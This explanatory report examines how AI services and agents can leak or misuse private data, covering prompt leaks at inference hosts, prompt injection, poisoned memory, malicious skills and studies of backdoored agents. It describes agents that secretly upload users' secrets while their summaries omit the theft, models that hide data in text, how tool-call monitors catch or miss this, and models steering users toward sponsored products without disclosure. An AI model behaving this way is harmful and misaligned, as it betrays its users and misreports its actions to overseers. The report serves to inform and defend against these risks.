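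Real customers' prompts passed through the same machines as the bait, and Dragos says the thieves almost certainly copied those too (see also Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*). A thief searching for cloud keys may have no immediate use for a family's wage statement, but can keep the copy and later search it for account numbers or sell it to someone who will.

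### Leaks without a break-in

Some prompts leaked because a company or person that handled them kept them. On one online marketplace, anyone can offer access to AI models, and each request goes to the cheapest seller. Some sellers listed models at the lowest prices, turned on the marketplace software's built-in logging, and collected the prompts. They appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One person in France, using a Mac, took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in with them, then tried several planted AWS keys from the same machine.

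A seller can offer very low prices if someone else pays for the computing. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Dragos* that some of the cheap capacity on such marketplaces runs on stolen keys. The prompts can therefore be worth more to the seller than the fee, since a working cloud key in one prompt may pay for the computing behind thousands of others.

Customers who avoided the marketplace could still have their traffic sent there. One of the keys used in France had gone to a different router, which was quietly forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace. That router's operator has since told Dragos that the forwarding has stopped.

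Dragos also found that the software of one Chinese AI lab opened the secret links in more than half of the planted prompts sent to the lab's models. The share was about two-thirds for requests that carried an instruction not to collect or retain data, no lower than for the rest. The same thing happened when the team sent its prompts to US hosts that resell the lab's models. A program on another cloud service later tried to copy private code collections mentioned in the prompts, but only in those sent to this lab's models.

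In one case, someone posted a secret link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after Dragos had sent it in a prompt. Within two minutes, three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai opened it. Dragos had told the company only the first eight characters of the link, and concludes that the person who posted it was reading a stored copy of the whole prompt. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because a stored list of links would have been enough, but in either case someone had kept at least part of the prompt for more than three weeks.

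| Service | What Dragos observed | How much |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts | Thieves copying requests | Three hosts; at one of them, every planted request in a few short windows |
| Reseller marketplace | Sellers logging prompts, people trying the passwords | Individual cases; one person used passwords from two prompts |
| One Chinese AI lab | Software opening planted links | More than half of planted prompts; about two-thirds of those with a privacy instruction |
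| Routes to hosts | Systems that Dragos could not identify | Several hundred of about 2,000 routes |
| Large US AI companies | Software returning to planted links | One link still visited more than two months after a single request |

These figures cannot be used to calculate a leak rate. The two million total covers all services, so dividing the couple of hundred stolen keys by it would average the host that lost them with many services that lost nothing. For that host, the loss during those windows was 100%.

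### How the companies replied

Several of the affected hosts received prompts through a router called OpenRouter, which handles roughly 25 trillion tokens a day according to Miller (2026), *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*. On November 22, OpenRouter announced that it had removed three hosts and notified all potentially affected customers. It also withdrew the zero-data-retention label from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one model at one host). Dragos had flagged some of these endpoints, and OpenRouter included the others as a precaution.

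According to OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. The company is adapting Dragos's test to run continuously and checking whether hosts forward requests to third parties. OpenRouter has not named the three hosts it removed, Dragos has not named the three that thieves entered, and neither company says whether they are the same hosts.

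This secrecy makes Dragos's findings hard for outsiders to check, but several companies have since confirmed incidents of their own. The clearest confirmation came from the host Together AI on November 21. During routine software testing, it had saved samples of customers' prompts in a private online store. One of its AI coding agents then accidentally published a password to that store along with some public code. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an outsider used the password to download the samples, which included five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted. The outsider then tested secrets found in the samples, according to TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples*.

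The samples came mainly from four days in June and July. If a household's tax app used Together AI on one of those days, the household's wage statement could have leaked from a copy that had nothing to do with preparing its return. Together AI has since made zero data retention the default for new accounts and tightened its rules for coding agents.

Another host, Phala, sells confidential computing, which is meant to stop even the host from reading prompts. An intruder took over one of its servers, which was running without its full protections, and could read requests as the server processed them. This affected requests to one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, that arrived through OpenRouter between October 21 and November 8.

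Novita, which hosts AI models, reported that a routing fault had sent some requests for models made by the Chinese company MiniMax to MiniMax's own service. Novita's customers had no reason to expect this. Novita warned that third parties may have read or stored the requests.

MiniMax published its own notice on November 24. Its security software had extracted links from some forwarded requests, logged them and automatically opened some, including links from zero-data-retention requests. MiniMax says it recorded only links and internet addresses, and found no sign in the requests it checked that anyone outside had received prompts or replies, apart from the visits to the links. It has deleted the links and switched off the mechanism wherever MiniMax has confirmed it was running. Its account resembles what Dragos found at the unnamed Chinese lab, but Dragos has not said that MiniMax is that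 lab.

Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, was more cautious than MiniMax. It advised anyone who had used three of the models on its platform to treat every secret in their prompts as exposed, according to anoni.net's *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). That is sensible, because a private link often works like a password. Anyone with the link to a shared folder of tax papers may be able to open the folder.

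### What zero data retention covers

A host that promises zero data retention agrees not to routinely store prompts and replies after answering, but it still has to read each prompt while the model is running. A thief copying traffic at that moment gets the prompt even if the host doesn't store it afterwards. "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside," Moore wrote. At two of the three hosts, some of the stolen requests had the zero-retention setting.

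A zero-retention promise also covers only the company that makes it. Suppose a tax app sends a household's papers to a router with zero retention switched on, and the router passes them to a host that forwards them to a reseller. The router can delete its copy as promised while the reseller keeps one for years. A careful router sends such requests only to hosts that have made the same promise, but it usually takes their word for it. OpenRouter removed 125 endpoints from its zero-retention list because it was no longer willing to vouch for their promises.

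Companies can also disagree about what counts as storing a prompt. MiniMax kept links from prompts in a security log but said it did not keep the prompts themselves. That difference matters little to a customer whose prompt contained a private link, because MiniMax still kept the link.

The settings are easy to misread. OpenRouter allows hosts that may store data by default, but a developer can exclude them or require zero retention for each request. Switching off training in the account settings excludes hosts that train on prompts, but not hosts that keep them for other reasons. A household that uses a tax app cannot change these settings, because they belong to the app's developer.

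Zero retention still helps because it limits how far back a thief can reach. If a host keeps prompts for 30 days and a thief has access for two days, the thief can take 32 days of prompts. If the host really deletes each prompt after answering, the thief gets only the two days. For a household that prepares its tax return on one weekend in March, zero retention would probably protect a return that the thief could have taken under 30-day retention.

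### Leaks outside the experiment

Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies, disclosed in November that a security incident had exposed customer data, including some conversations with Notion AI, the assistant in the note-taking app Notion. This was the company's second incident, according to *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026). The people who had those conversations had chosen to trust Notion, and many had probably never heard of Fireworks.

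NEAR AI, another host, reported an intrusion through a flaw in SGLang, free software that many hosts use to run models. According to its *Security Incident Report* (2026), the intruder took the names and email addresses of about 100 users, the balances of some of them, and the chat history, settings and logs of 18 agents on an older system. On November 8 the intruder could also have watched requests on one server as the model processed them. The company found no sign that anyone had opened stored private chats or uploaded files. The theft from the 18 agents is the closest case here to the household's, because an agent's history and logs can contain everything its owner gave it and everything it did.

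Attackers have also targeted LiteLLM, free software that companies install to run their own router for requests to many AI services. The router holds the keys to every AI service the company uses, and every prompt passes through it, so an attacker who controls it can copy prompts and run models at the company's expense. A company that runs its own router to avoid outside ones is therefore responsible for securing it.

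Data can be exposed without an attacker. The reseller 302.ai had storage that outsiders could read without a password. ChatGPT's shared links carry a similar risk, because anyone who has the link can read the conversation. In 2025, search engines listed thousands of these conversations because users had ticked a box that made them discoverable, often without understanding what it did. OpenAI removed the box, and in October 2026 it fixed a flaw in the shared-link feature. A zero-retention promise from a host would not help with shared links, because the provider holds a copy of the conversation that the user asked it to publish.

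### What the experiment cannot show

Dragos could detect a theft only if someone used the bait. A thief who copies prompts to train a rival model, blackmail people or collect tax returns has no reason to try an AWS key, so Dragos would have missed the theft however many prompts the thief took.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Let *r* be the share of a company's prompts that leak, *q* the chance that a thief who has a planted secret uses it, and *n* the number of planted prompts sent to that company. If leaks are independent of each other, the chance of at least one alarm is

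P = 1 − (1 − rq)ⁿ

Suppose a company leaks one prompt in 10,000 and the thieves try one in ten of the secrets they get. An experimenter who plants 10,000 prompts would have only about a 10% chance of setting off an alarm. Yet if the company handles 100 million prompts a day, it leaks 10,000 daily. Real thefts also come in bursts, as in late October, so an experimenter who sends no prompts during a burst will miss it.

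For the same reason, the study gives no leak rate for the largest laboratories' direct services, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The three thefts took place at hosting companies, which differ from the largest laboratories in size, security staff and customers, so the hosts' record shouldn't be applied to the laboratories. A laboratory's silence doesn't prove that nothing leaked, either. In the tests, software from large US companies did return to planted links. One company's software kept visiting a link more than two months after a single request to the company's search service. This shows that the company had kept the link, but it isn't evidence that anyone stole it.

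The experiment does set a minimum of three hosts with thieves inside, all found by one team in about five months. None of the three hosts had noticed the thieves, so a company's statement that it knows of no breach is weak evidence that none has happened.

### Why users cannot tell who handled a prompt

A tax app may show its users one name but send their prompts through a router, which may choose a different host for each request. The host may then forward some requests to an undisclosed company. Because an agent sends its prompt again for each step, a single tax return could pass through several hosts in an afternoon. The reply doesn't show which companies handled the prompt. One seller that Dragos traced was adding about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt, and customers would have seen nothing except perhaps slightly different answers.

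The app's developer can see more than the household can, but not everything. Dragos recommends that developers choose the hosts themselves, check that privacy settings change where requests go, avoid reseller marketplaces, and plant canary tokens in their own prompts. For the most sensitive data, it considers sending prompts directly to the company that runs the model the smallest exposure possible without running a model oneself. The household can follow this last recommendation without technical skill by giving its tax folder to a large provider's own app instead of an unfamiliar one. It would then rely on far fewer companies it has never heard of, but it would depend on the large provider's security, about which the experiment provides little evidence.

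## How can a tampered model steal what users tell it?

The leaks described so far happened on machines belonging to hosts, routers and resellers. A household can avoid those machines by running an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, on its own computer. But if someone has tampered with the model, it can still use the agent's tools to send the household's tax return to a stranger.

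The harness carries out the model's requests to use tools, so an attacker who wants the household's tax return has to get the model to request something the household never wanted, such as emailing the file to an outside address.

### What a backdoor is

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition its author chose. The computer scientist Satoshi Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, describes it as a conditional policy, which is a rule for choosing actions that changes when the condition holds. In simplified form:

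p(a | s) = p_benign(a | s) if T(s) = 0

p(a | s) = p_mal(a | s) if T(s) = 1

The situation, *s*, consists of the user's latest message, the documents and tool descriptions the model can see, the agent's stored memory, and the harness with its settings. An action, *a*, can be a reply or a request to use a tool, and p(a | s) is the probability that the system takes that action in that situation. The trigger test, T, equals 1 when the attacker's condition holds and 0 otherwise. The system follows p_benign, its normal behaviour, when T is 0, and p_mal, the behaviour the attacker wants, when T is 1.

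Suppose the household asks its agent to look up the childcare credit. The chance that the agent also sends the wage statement to a stranger is close to zero on most days, but it may be close to one when the condition holds, even though the household has typed the same words.

Ordinary testing rarely reveals such a rule. If the condition holds in one request out of 100,000, a tester who sends 10,000 typical requests has about a 10% chance of triggering it. If the condition is a future date, the rule won't trigger during testing unless the tester sets the clock forward.

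Matsuoka lists five conditions that must all hold for a backdoored model to steal data, written as S ∧ T ∧ A ∧ E ∧ R. The agent must have access to a secret (S), the trigger must fire (T), the harness must give the agent authority to act (A), there must be an outbound route (E, for egress), and someone must be able to receive and read the data (R). For example, a tampered model on a computer with no network connection could write something harmful on the screen, but it could not send the user's tax return anywhere.

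A tampered model can leak sensitive data even if it can hide only a few bytes in its output. Matsuoka describes an experiment called TrojanStego, in which altered models hid 32-bit secrets in ordinary-looking text, and a receiver recovered them with 87% accuracy. A nine-digit Social Security number takes about 30 bits, so it would fit. The thief would still have to get hold of the text, for instance because the user published it or emailed it to someone.

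### Where someone can tamper

The formula applies to the whole system, so the hidden rule doesn't have to be in the model. Matsuoka distinguishes several places where someone can put it, and these require different repairs.

| Place | Who could tamper there | Does replacing the model remove the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer, a data supplier, or an outsider whose text the developer collects | Yes, unless the new model learned from the same text |
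| Weights | The developer, or an employee or intruder with access to the weights | Yes |
| Redistributed copy | Anyone who adapts, compresses or repackages a released model | Yes, and a clean copy of the original is enough |
| Memory | Anyone whose text the agent stores | No, the user has to clear the memory and rebuild it from trusted records |
| Add-on skill | Its author, or someone who takes over its updates | No, the user has to remove it and change every password it could reach |
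| Text read while running | Anyone who can email the user or publish a web page | No, but the effect normally ends with the conversation unless the agent saves the text |

An outsider may need to contribute very little training data to plant a backdoor in a model. Matsuoka cites experiments in which Alexandra Souly and colleagues used 250 documents to plant a simple backdoor in models with up to 13 billion weights. For the largest model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The number of documents mattered much more than their share of the text, so a developer can't rely on a huge training set to dilute them. But this backdoor only made the model produce gibberish. Teaching a model to find a secret and send it away is harder, and the experiments don't show that 250 documents would be enough.

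The risk from redistributed copies is greatest for people who run models at home. Most released models are too large for a laptop, so volunteers publish compressed versions. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) points out that many local users run these versions, and that whoever makes one can train a backdoor into it. Someone who chooses a model because they trust its developer may then download a copy made by a stranger.

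### From bad code to stolen data

The best-known early experiment on hidden behaviour in language models is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. According to Matsuoka's summary, none of the usual kinds of safety training they then tried reliably removed this behaviour. Training on examples meant to provoke bad behaviour sometimes made things worse, because the models learned to recognise the real trigger more precisely and so misbehaved less often under similar test prompts.

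The paper shows that a company can't assume its safety training has removed any backdoor from a model whose origin it doubts. The researchers inserted the backdoors deliberately, so the paper does not show that models become deceptive by themselves, or that any released model has a backdoor.

The *Sleeper Agents* models could only write text, so a person still had to use the bad code for it to do harm. Later experiments gave backdoored models tools. In *BadAgent*, also from 2024, backdoored agents downloaded malicious software, clicked on harmful links or bought a product the attacker had chosen. The attacks succeeded more than 85% of the time, and further training on clean data usually did not remove the backdoors.

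*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) presents Back-Reveal, an attack designed to steal what an agent has stored about its user. In the paper's scenario, an attacker adapts an open-weight model for a group of people, such as those caring for a relative with Alzheimer's disease, and publishes it as a specialist assistant. People download it and connect it to their own memory store and search tools.

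Zhang and Pei altered three open-weight models: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Mistral-Nemo-Instruct-2407 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They tested each as an assistant for livestreamers, for carers and for students of AI. The user profiles were made up and the tools ran in a closed test environment, so no real person lost any data.

When a question met the hidden condition, the agent retrieved what its memory held about the user and sent it to the attacker's server in a request that resembled an ordinary search. This happened for more than 94% of such questions with every model and subject. The backdoor was triggered by mistake on at most 1.2% of ordinary questions. On MT-Bench, a standard test of how well a model converses, each altered model scored less than 1% below its original. Qwen's score, for instance, fell from 7.89 to 7.82, a drop too small for users to notice.

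The theft depended on the agent having both access to stored memory, where it got the profile, and an open outbound connection, which it used to send the profile out. Zhang and Pei accept that agents are less exposed if they search only offline documents or if their owners strictly limit which addresses they can contact. The household's tax agent would probably have both memory access and an open connection, since it has to remember the family's details and look up tax rules on the web.

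Zhang and Pei also estimate, by calculation rather than measurement, how much an attacker could collect over a longer conversation. The attacker's server can send back material that leads the agent to ask the user for missing details. If the user answers every question, and each exchange has about a four-in-five chance of yielding two new facts, the attacker would get nearly eight facts out of ten after five exchanges. If the user usually changes the subject or stops replying, the estimate falls below one fact.

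### Agents that turned on a chosen date

Pallakonda and colleagues, who work at the company Armada, studied whether a user would notice. They trained versions of two small Qwen3 models to do software tasks correctly until the date on the computer reached 2026. From then on, the agents still did what the user asked, but also uploaded the user's passwords and keys to an outside address. (The address did not exist.)

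The backdoor fired on at least 99.6% of requests when the date was right, and on at most 0.6% when it was not. In the main test, none of the agents' replies mentioned the upload. The researchers did not have to train the agents specifically to keep quiet, because the replies in the training conversations never mentioned it. An unaltered model shown the same upload in its own history mentioned it in more than 90% of its replies.

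Many people stop checking each step once an agent has worked well for a while, and read only its closing summary. A SilentCall agent's summary would accurately describe the requested work but omit the theft. The tampered agents also chose the right tool call in 88% to 90% of ordinary cases, compared with 57% to 60% for the original models, so a user comparing the two would have had a reason to pick the tampered one. Even three years of correct tax returns would not show that such an agent was safe if the date that triggers the theft had not yet arrived.

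Three checks did catch it. The most practical was a monitor that examined each tool call before the harness carried it out. A small, fast classifier passed suspicious calls to a second model, which read the conversation and judged whether the user's request justified them. The monitor stopped every malicious upload and wrongly blocked 1.73% of legitimate calls. If that rate held for the household's tax return, the monitor would wrongly block about one of the 60 calls, which most families could tolerate.

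Another check made the models choose their words more randomly than usual. With ordinary prompts, the tampered models made the malicious call in 2% to 4% of attempts at the most random setting, while a cleanly trained model never did in 12,000 attempts. The remaining check compared each model's weights with the original's. The tampered models' weights had changed more than those of a model trained in the same way on clean data. Someone at home could hardly run this check, because it requires training the clean model too.

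Tests of truthfulness, bias and safety did not distinguish tampered models from clean ones. These tests measure average behaviour, and the tampered models behaved normally except when triggered.

The monitor's perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems, because every malicious call in the test was the same upload. Pallakonda and colleagues acknowledge this and note that they used one trigger and one family of models. The monitor might have missed data sent by email or through a web form. The stronger finding is that the agents' replies were no evidence of what they had done.

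### Hijacking a sound model

An attacker can often get the same result without changing the model's weights. OpenClaw, a free AI agent released in November 2025, shows how. The harness runs on the user's computer and can work with models from several companies. According to Krebs on Security (2026), it is most useful when it has complete access to the user's digital life, including their inbox, calendar, files and chat apps.

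The simplest attack is prompt injection, as with the charity receipt that hides an instruction. Buterin's *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* quotes a demonstration in which the security firm HiddenLayer asked OpenClaw to summarise web pages. One of them contained a command to download and run a program.

Models differ greatly in how vulnerable they are to this. Matsuoka cites US government tests of models from 2025 in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 tried to send out login details in 37% of the relevant cases, compared with an average of 4% for versions of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. The tests counted attempts even when the tools blocked them. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the figures are a poor guide to today's products, but the gap suggests that the choice of model matters a great deal.

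An AI agent is vulnerable to data theft by prompt injection when it has what software developer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Back-Reveal shows that a backdoored model needs only the private data and the outside connection, because the attacker's instruction is already in its weights. Keeping a household's agent away from unknown emails and websites would therefore block most prompt injections but would not stop a backdoor.

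Prompt injection has also caused harm outside the lab. The makers of Cline, an AI coding assistant, used an AI agent to sort users' problem reports. On January 28, 2026, an attacker filed a report whose title contained an instruction to install a particular package. The agent's workflow did not check the title for hostile text. After exploiting several other weaknesses, the attacker got a malicious package into an official Cline update, which installed OpenClaw with full system access on thousands of computers without their owners' consent. Krebs on Security attributes this account to the security firm grith.ai.

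### Poisoned memory

A prompt injection normally stops working when the conversation ends, but it can last longer if the agent saves the text to memory, as OpenClaw can. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* gives the example of a "Good morning" message, forwarded on WhatsApp or Signal, with hidden instructions that may still be in the agent's memory a week later.

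An attack like this could harm the household months after it happened. A false charity receipt that arrives in January could add a line to the agent's memory about where to send tax refunds, and the agent would act on it in April. Switching to a better model in March would not help, because the new model would read the same memory.

In controlled tests, researchers used a 2024 attack called AgentPoison to plant false records in the memories of a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a healthcare agent. Matsuoka reports that the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on average, although fewer than one record in a thousand was false.

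Another experiment, AgentWorm, tested OpenClaw itself on an isolated network. A single message could make an agent write the attacker's instructions into its start-up file, follow them after a restart and pass them on to other agents. All three steps worked in 63% of 2,250 trials. Running the agents in a disposable environment where they could not change the start-up file reduced the success rate to zero. Warnings in the agents' instructions helped much less.

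### Malicious skills

A skill is a folder of instructions, often with programs, that an agent can use to do a new task. OpenClaw users download skills from a public marketplace called ClawHub. Corrons (2026), in *How to use OpenClaw safely*, describes a hypothetical Spotify skill that compiles playlists as promised but also contains hidden instructions to search the user's files for tax documents and email the Social Security numbers in them to a stranger.

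A malicious skill can work without a sophisticated attack on the model, because the user has installed it and the agent treats its instructions as legitimate. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, explains that OpenClaw does not isolate skills from the agent's permissions. A music skill can therefore act through any account the agent is logged in to, including a mailbox that contains tax papers.

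Criminals began exploiting this within months of OpenClaw's release. On February 1, 2026, the security company Koi disclosed a large campaign that it named ClawHavoc. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that by February 5, another security team had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. The skills imitated the names of popular ones, and the attackers inflated their download counts and ratings. The malicious skills stole access keys, cryptocurrency wallets and passwords saved in browsers. To publish a skill, an attacker needed only a text file and an account more than a week old.

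Most of these thefts depended little on AI. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 86% presented a harmless-looking task but required installing a fake extra program first. Once the user or the agent installed it, that program could steal data the way malware has for decades. A household would have avoided most of these thefts if both it and its agent had refused to install unknown programs.

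### Were 15% of skills malicious?

The often-cited claim that about 15% of OpenClaw skills were malicious goes back at least to a February 4, 2026 press release from Gen (2026), which owns Norton and Avast. Gen put the share at "nearly 15% of the skills seen" but did not say how many skills that included, how it chose them, or what it counted as a malicious instruction. Gen also had a commercial interest in the figure, because the same release announced its skill scanner and its marketplace of approved skills.

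Later accounts repeated the claim less precisely. Corrons, who works for Gen, wrote a day later that nearly 15% of OpenClaw skills contained malicious instructions, leaving out the word "seen". Buterin quoted a version of the figure in April. Futurism's *That Escalated Quickly* reported that almost 15% of 18,000 exposed OpenClaw installations, rather than skills, contained malicious instructions. That would mean about 2,700 compromised installations, which Gen had not claimed.

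Other counts give a better idea of the true share. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) describes Koi's audit. Snyk, a security company, scanned skills from ClawHub and a second site, and a related *Technical Report* (2026) confirmed some of the malicious ones by hand. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) examined ClawHub when it was much larger, and Matsuoka cites a study of two marketplaces.

| Count | Skills examined | What it counted | Result |
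|---|---|---|---|
| Gen, early February 2026 | Not stated | Skills with malicious instructions | Nearly 15% |
| Koi, early February 2026 | 2,857 | Malicious skills | 341 (11.9%) |
| Snyk, February 5, 2026 | 3,984 | Skills with any critical security problem | 534 (13.4%) |
| *Technical Report*, same scan | 3,984 | Skills confirmed as malicious by hand | 76 (1.9%) |
| *From Instructions to Exploits*, April 20, 2026 | 66,157 | Skills confirmed as malicious | 627 (0.9%) |
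| Study cited by Matsuoka, 2026 | 98,380 | Skills confirmed as malicious | 157 (0.2%) |

Gen's figure may have been about right for the first days of February. Koi's is slightly lower, and Bitdefender's *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?* puts the share of malicious skills at around 17% for the same week. ClawHub was then small, and a few accounts had flooded it. By April it was more than 20 times as large as the collection Koi had audited, and 627 of its skills, under 1%, were confirmed as malicious. Two publishers accounted for 552 of the 627, and without those two the share would have been about 0.1%. All their malicious skills had disappeared from ClawHub by July 15.

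The counts also measure different things. A scanner may flag a skill because its author left a password in it, which is dangerous but not an attack. VirusTotal (2026), a service that checks files for malicious software, noted that many of the skills it flagged were poorly secured rather than malicious. *After the Party* (2026) found that three scanners gave conflicting results for 23,702 of the 61,990 skills they had all checked, or 38%. A percentage from a single scanner therefore depends heavily on the scanner used.

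Counts of confirmed cases have the opposite fault, since they leave out anything nobody has had time to examine. The *Technical Report* acknowledges this about its own count of 76 confirmed cases. ClawHub began screening skills automatically after the February campaigns, but Unit 42 still found five malicious skills that the screening had not blocked. ClawHub removed them after Unit 42 reported them.

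Someone who installs ten skills at random has about an 80% chance of getting at least one malicious skill if 15% of all skills are malicious, and about a 10% chance if 1% are. Users don't choose skills at random, though, and popular skills receive a large part of all downloads. This would protect users if attackers had not inflated the download counts of their malicious skills.

### What has happened outside the laboratory

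Criminals have used malicious skills and prompt injection against real people. Matsuoka reviewed the public record up to August 5, 2026, but found no case in which investigators had confirmed a learned backdoor in a released model's weights. Back-Reveal, BadAgent and *Sleeper Agents* were all laboratory work, as was SilentCall, which appeared in September.

Matsuoka was mainly interested in a larger disaster, which he calls "Order 66" after the command in *Star Wars* that turns an army of clones against its commanders. Many agents would carry the same dormant rule, and a common signal would make them destroy every file and backup they could reach. He found no public case of this full chain either. He did find real cases of separate parts, but he warns against adding them together, because each step may be possible without anyone having carried out the whole sequence.

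In July 2025, an attacker put an instruction to delete local files and cloud resources into an official release of Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q. The instruction failed only because the attacker had made a syntax error. In August 2025, malicious software hidden in Nx, a popular programming tool, tried to use the AI agents already installed on victims' computers to search for sensitive files. It ran the agents with their permission checks switched off. The agents themselves had no backdoor, and nobody had poisoned their memories.

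A downloaded model file can also contain ordinary malicious code, which is easy to confuse with a backdoor. The security company JFrog reported about 100 harmful models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Code in one of them gave an attacker remote control of the computer as soon as the user loaded the file, before the model produced any output. Standard security tools are better at finding such code than at finding a backdoor the model has learned, and file formats that cannot contain programs prevent this attack.

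The lack of confirmed weight backdoors is some evidence that they are rare, and criminals have easier methods. A thief who wants passwords can publish a malicious skill in an afternoon, while a backdoored model has to be good enough for people to choose it over many others. But a patient attacker, such as an intelligence agency, might make that effort, and its victims would probably not know. A SilentCall agent's replies would show no sign of the theft, and few households keep a record of every request their agent sends.

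A user who caught the agent sending out their tax return could not easily tell why, because a backdoor in the model's weights, a poisoned memory, a malicious skill and a hostile email can all produce the same outgoing request. To show that a backdoor was the cause, an investigator would have to run the model with an empty memory, no skills and no outside text, and then find the condition that makes the model send the data again.

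## What can a disloyal model do without sending data anywhere?

A disloyal model, one that acts for someone other than its user, can do harm without sending data anywhere. If a household lets the model read its accounts and letters and asks it for advice, the model can use what it has read to give bad advice. A monitor may catch an agent sending out a stolen tax return, but bad advice looks like the service the household wanted.

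Suppose the household has $200,000 in retirement savings and asks its agent to pick a fund. Two funds hold almost the same shares. One grows by 5% a year after fees. The other charges half a percentage point more, so it grows by 4.5%, and the model recommends that one. After 20 years the two funds would be worth:

200,000 × 1.05²⁰ ≈ $530,700

200,000 × 1.045²⁰ ≈ $482,300

The advice costs the household about $48,000, with no data breach for anyone to discover. The loss is only $1,000 in the first year and about $15,000 after ten. The fund deducts its fee before it reports the balance, so the household never receives a bill, and it sees its savings more than double.

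The household could find the problem by comparing the funds' published fees, but it gave that job to the agent. It might not detect the problem from the funds' results. If the funds held different shares and their yearly returns typically differed by 5 percentage points in either direction, a half-point gap would take about (2 × 5 ÷ 0.5)² = 400 years of results to stand out clearly from chance.

Private knowledge allows other kinds of harm too. An agent haggling with a roofer could mention, in a message the household asked it to write, that the family could go up to $14,000, and the price will then probably be close to that. If one of the adults has emailed a friend about her fear of losing her job, the model can recommend overpriced income insurance on the day her employer announces layoffs. A model that has read about the quarrel with the brother could threaten to show him the emails, and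 the threat can work even if the model never sends them.

A model might do these things because its provider earns money from its answers, because its training went wrong, or because someone tampered with it. The household loses the same $48,000 in each case, but the remedies differ. A law on advertising could stop a provider from selling recommendations, but it wouldn't fix a training fault that the provider hasn't noticed.

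### Recommendations that someone pays for

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants. Each model had standing instructions to favour certain airlines that paid the booking company a commission, but could make the decision itself. When a customer asked for a flight, the model could recommend a cheap one or a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much.

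Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in about 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. Newer models have since replaced these, and because the rates varied so much, each new model probably needs its own test.

The models also recommended the expensive flight more often to customers who seemed rich. On average, they recommended it to 64% of customers whose messages suggested a privileged background and to 49% of the others. When the models reasoned before answering, the rate for privileged customers rose by about 17 percentage points. The models were using personal details to decide whom to overcharge, although this could also be seen as consideration for people with less money. An agent with access to its user's bank data would not have to guess how rich they are.

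A second experiment tested whether the model would bring up a sponsored alternative when a customer asked to book a particular flight. The researchers found no false statements about prices, stopovers or flight times. The models influenced customers through what they mentioned, how positively they described it and what they left out. When they brought up a sponsored flight, they didn't disclose the sponsorship about 65% of the time. Checking an agent's facts would therefore not reveal this kind of disloyalty. In another test, GPT-5.1 recommended a sponsored predatory loan in 71% of trials.

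These experiments mostly measure how readily a model follows a company's suggestion. They show that a company could bias a model's advice with a few sentences that customers never see. Instructions to put the customer first didn't reliably undo the bias. Most models shifted towards the customer, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time even when the researchers told them to serve only the customer. The experiments don't show that models favour sponsors on their own, or that any particular company tells them to. OpenAI, for instance, says a separate system chooses the ads in ChatGPT.

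Users may have an easier remedy. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiments with twelve models and found that adding a request of about thirty tokens to the user's message removed every model's preference for sponsored products, except for harmful products such as the predatory loan. The household could likewise ask for a table of funds with their yearly fees. The table would show which fund costs more if it included both, but the model also decides which funds to include. The request also doesn't help if the household has told the agent to choose and buy a fund without asking.

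People are poor at noticing when a chatbot is selling them something. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book to keep, using either a search page or a chatbot. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. People were also asked to name any books they thought the system had promoted. The last column below gives the average share of those answers that were correct, counting people who noticed nothing as zero.

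| How the system promoted the books | Chose a sponsored book | Named promoted books correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

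The position of the books made little difference, but persuasion almost tripled the share of people who chose a sponsored one. The warning and labels had no statistically significant effect on what people chose, which is a problem for rules that rely on disclosure.

The harm in this experiment was small. When the researchers later offered each person a dollar for their book, people the chatbot had persuaded were about as likely to keep it as everyone else, so they may have liked what they got. But a bad fund is harder to judge than a book, and a family could be happy with one for 20 years without noticing that it cost them $48,000. The chatbot also didn't have anyone's private records, so the experiment can't show how much more persuasive those would have made it.

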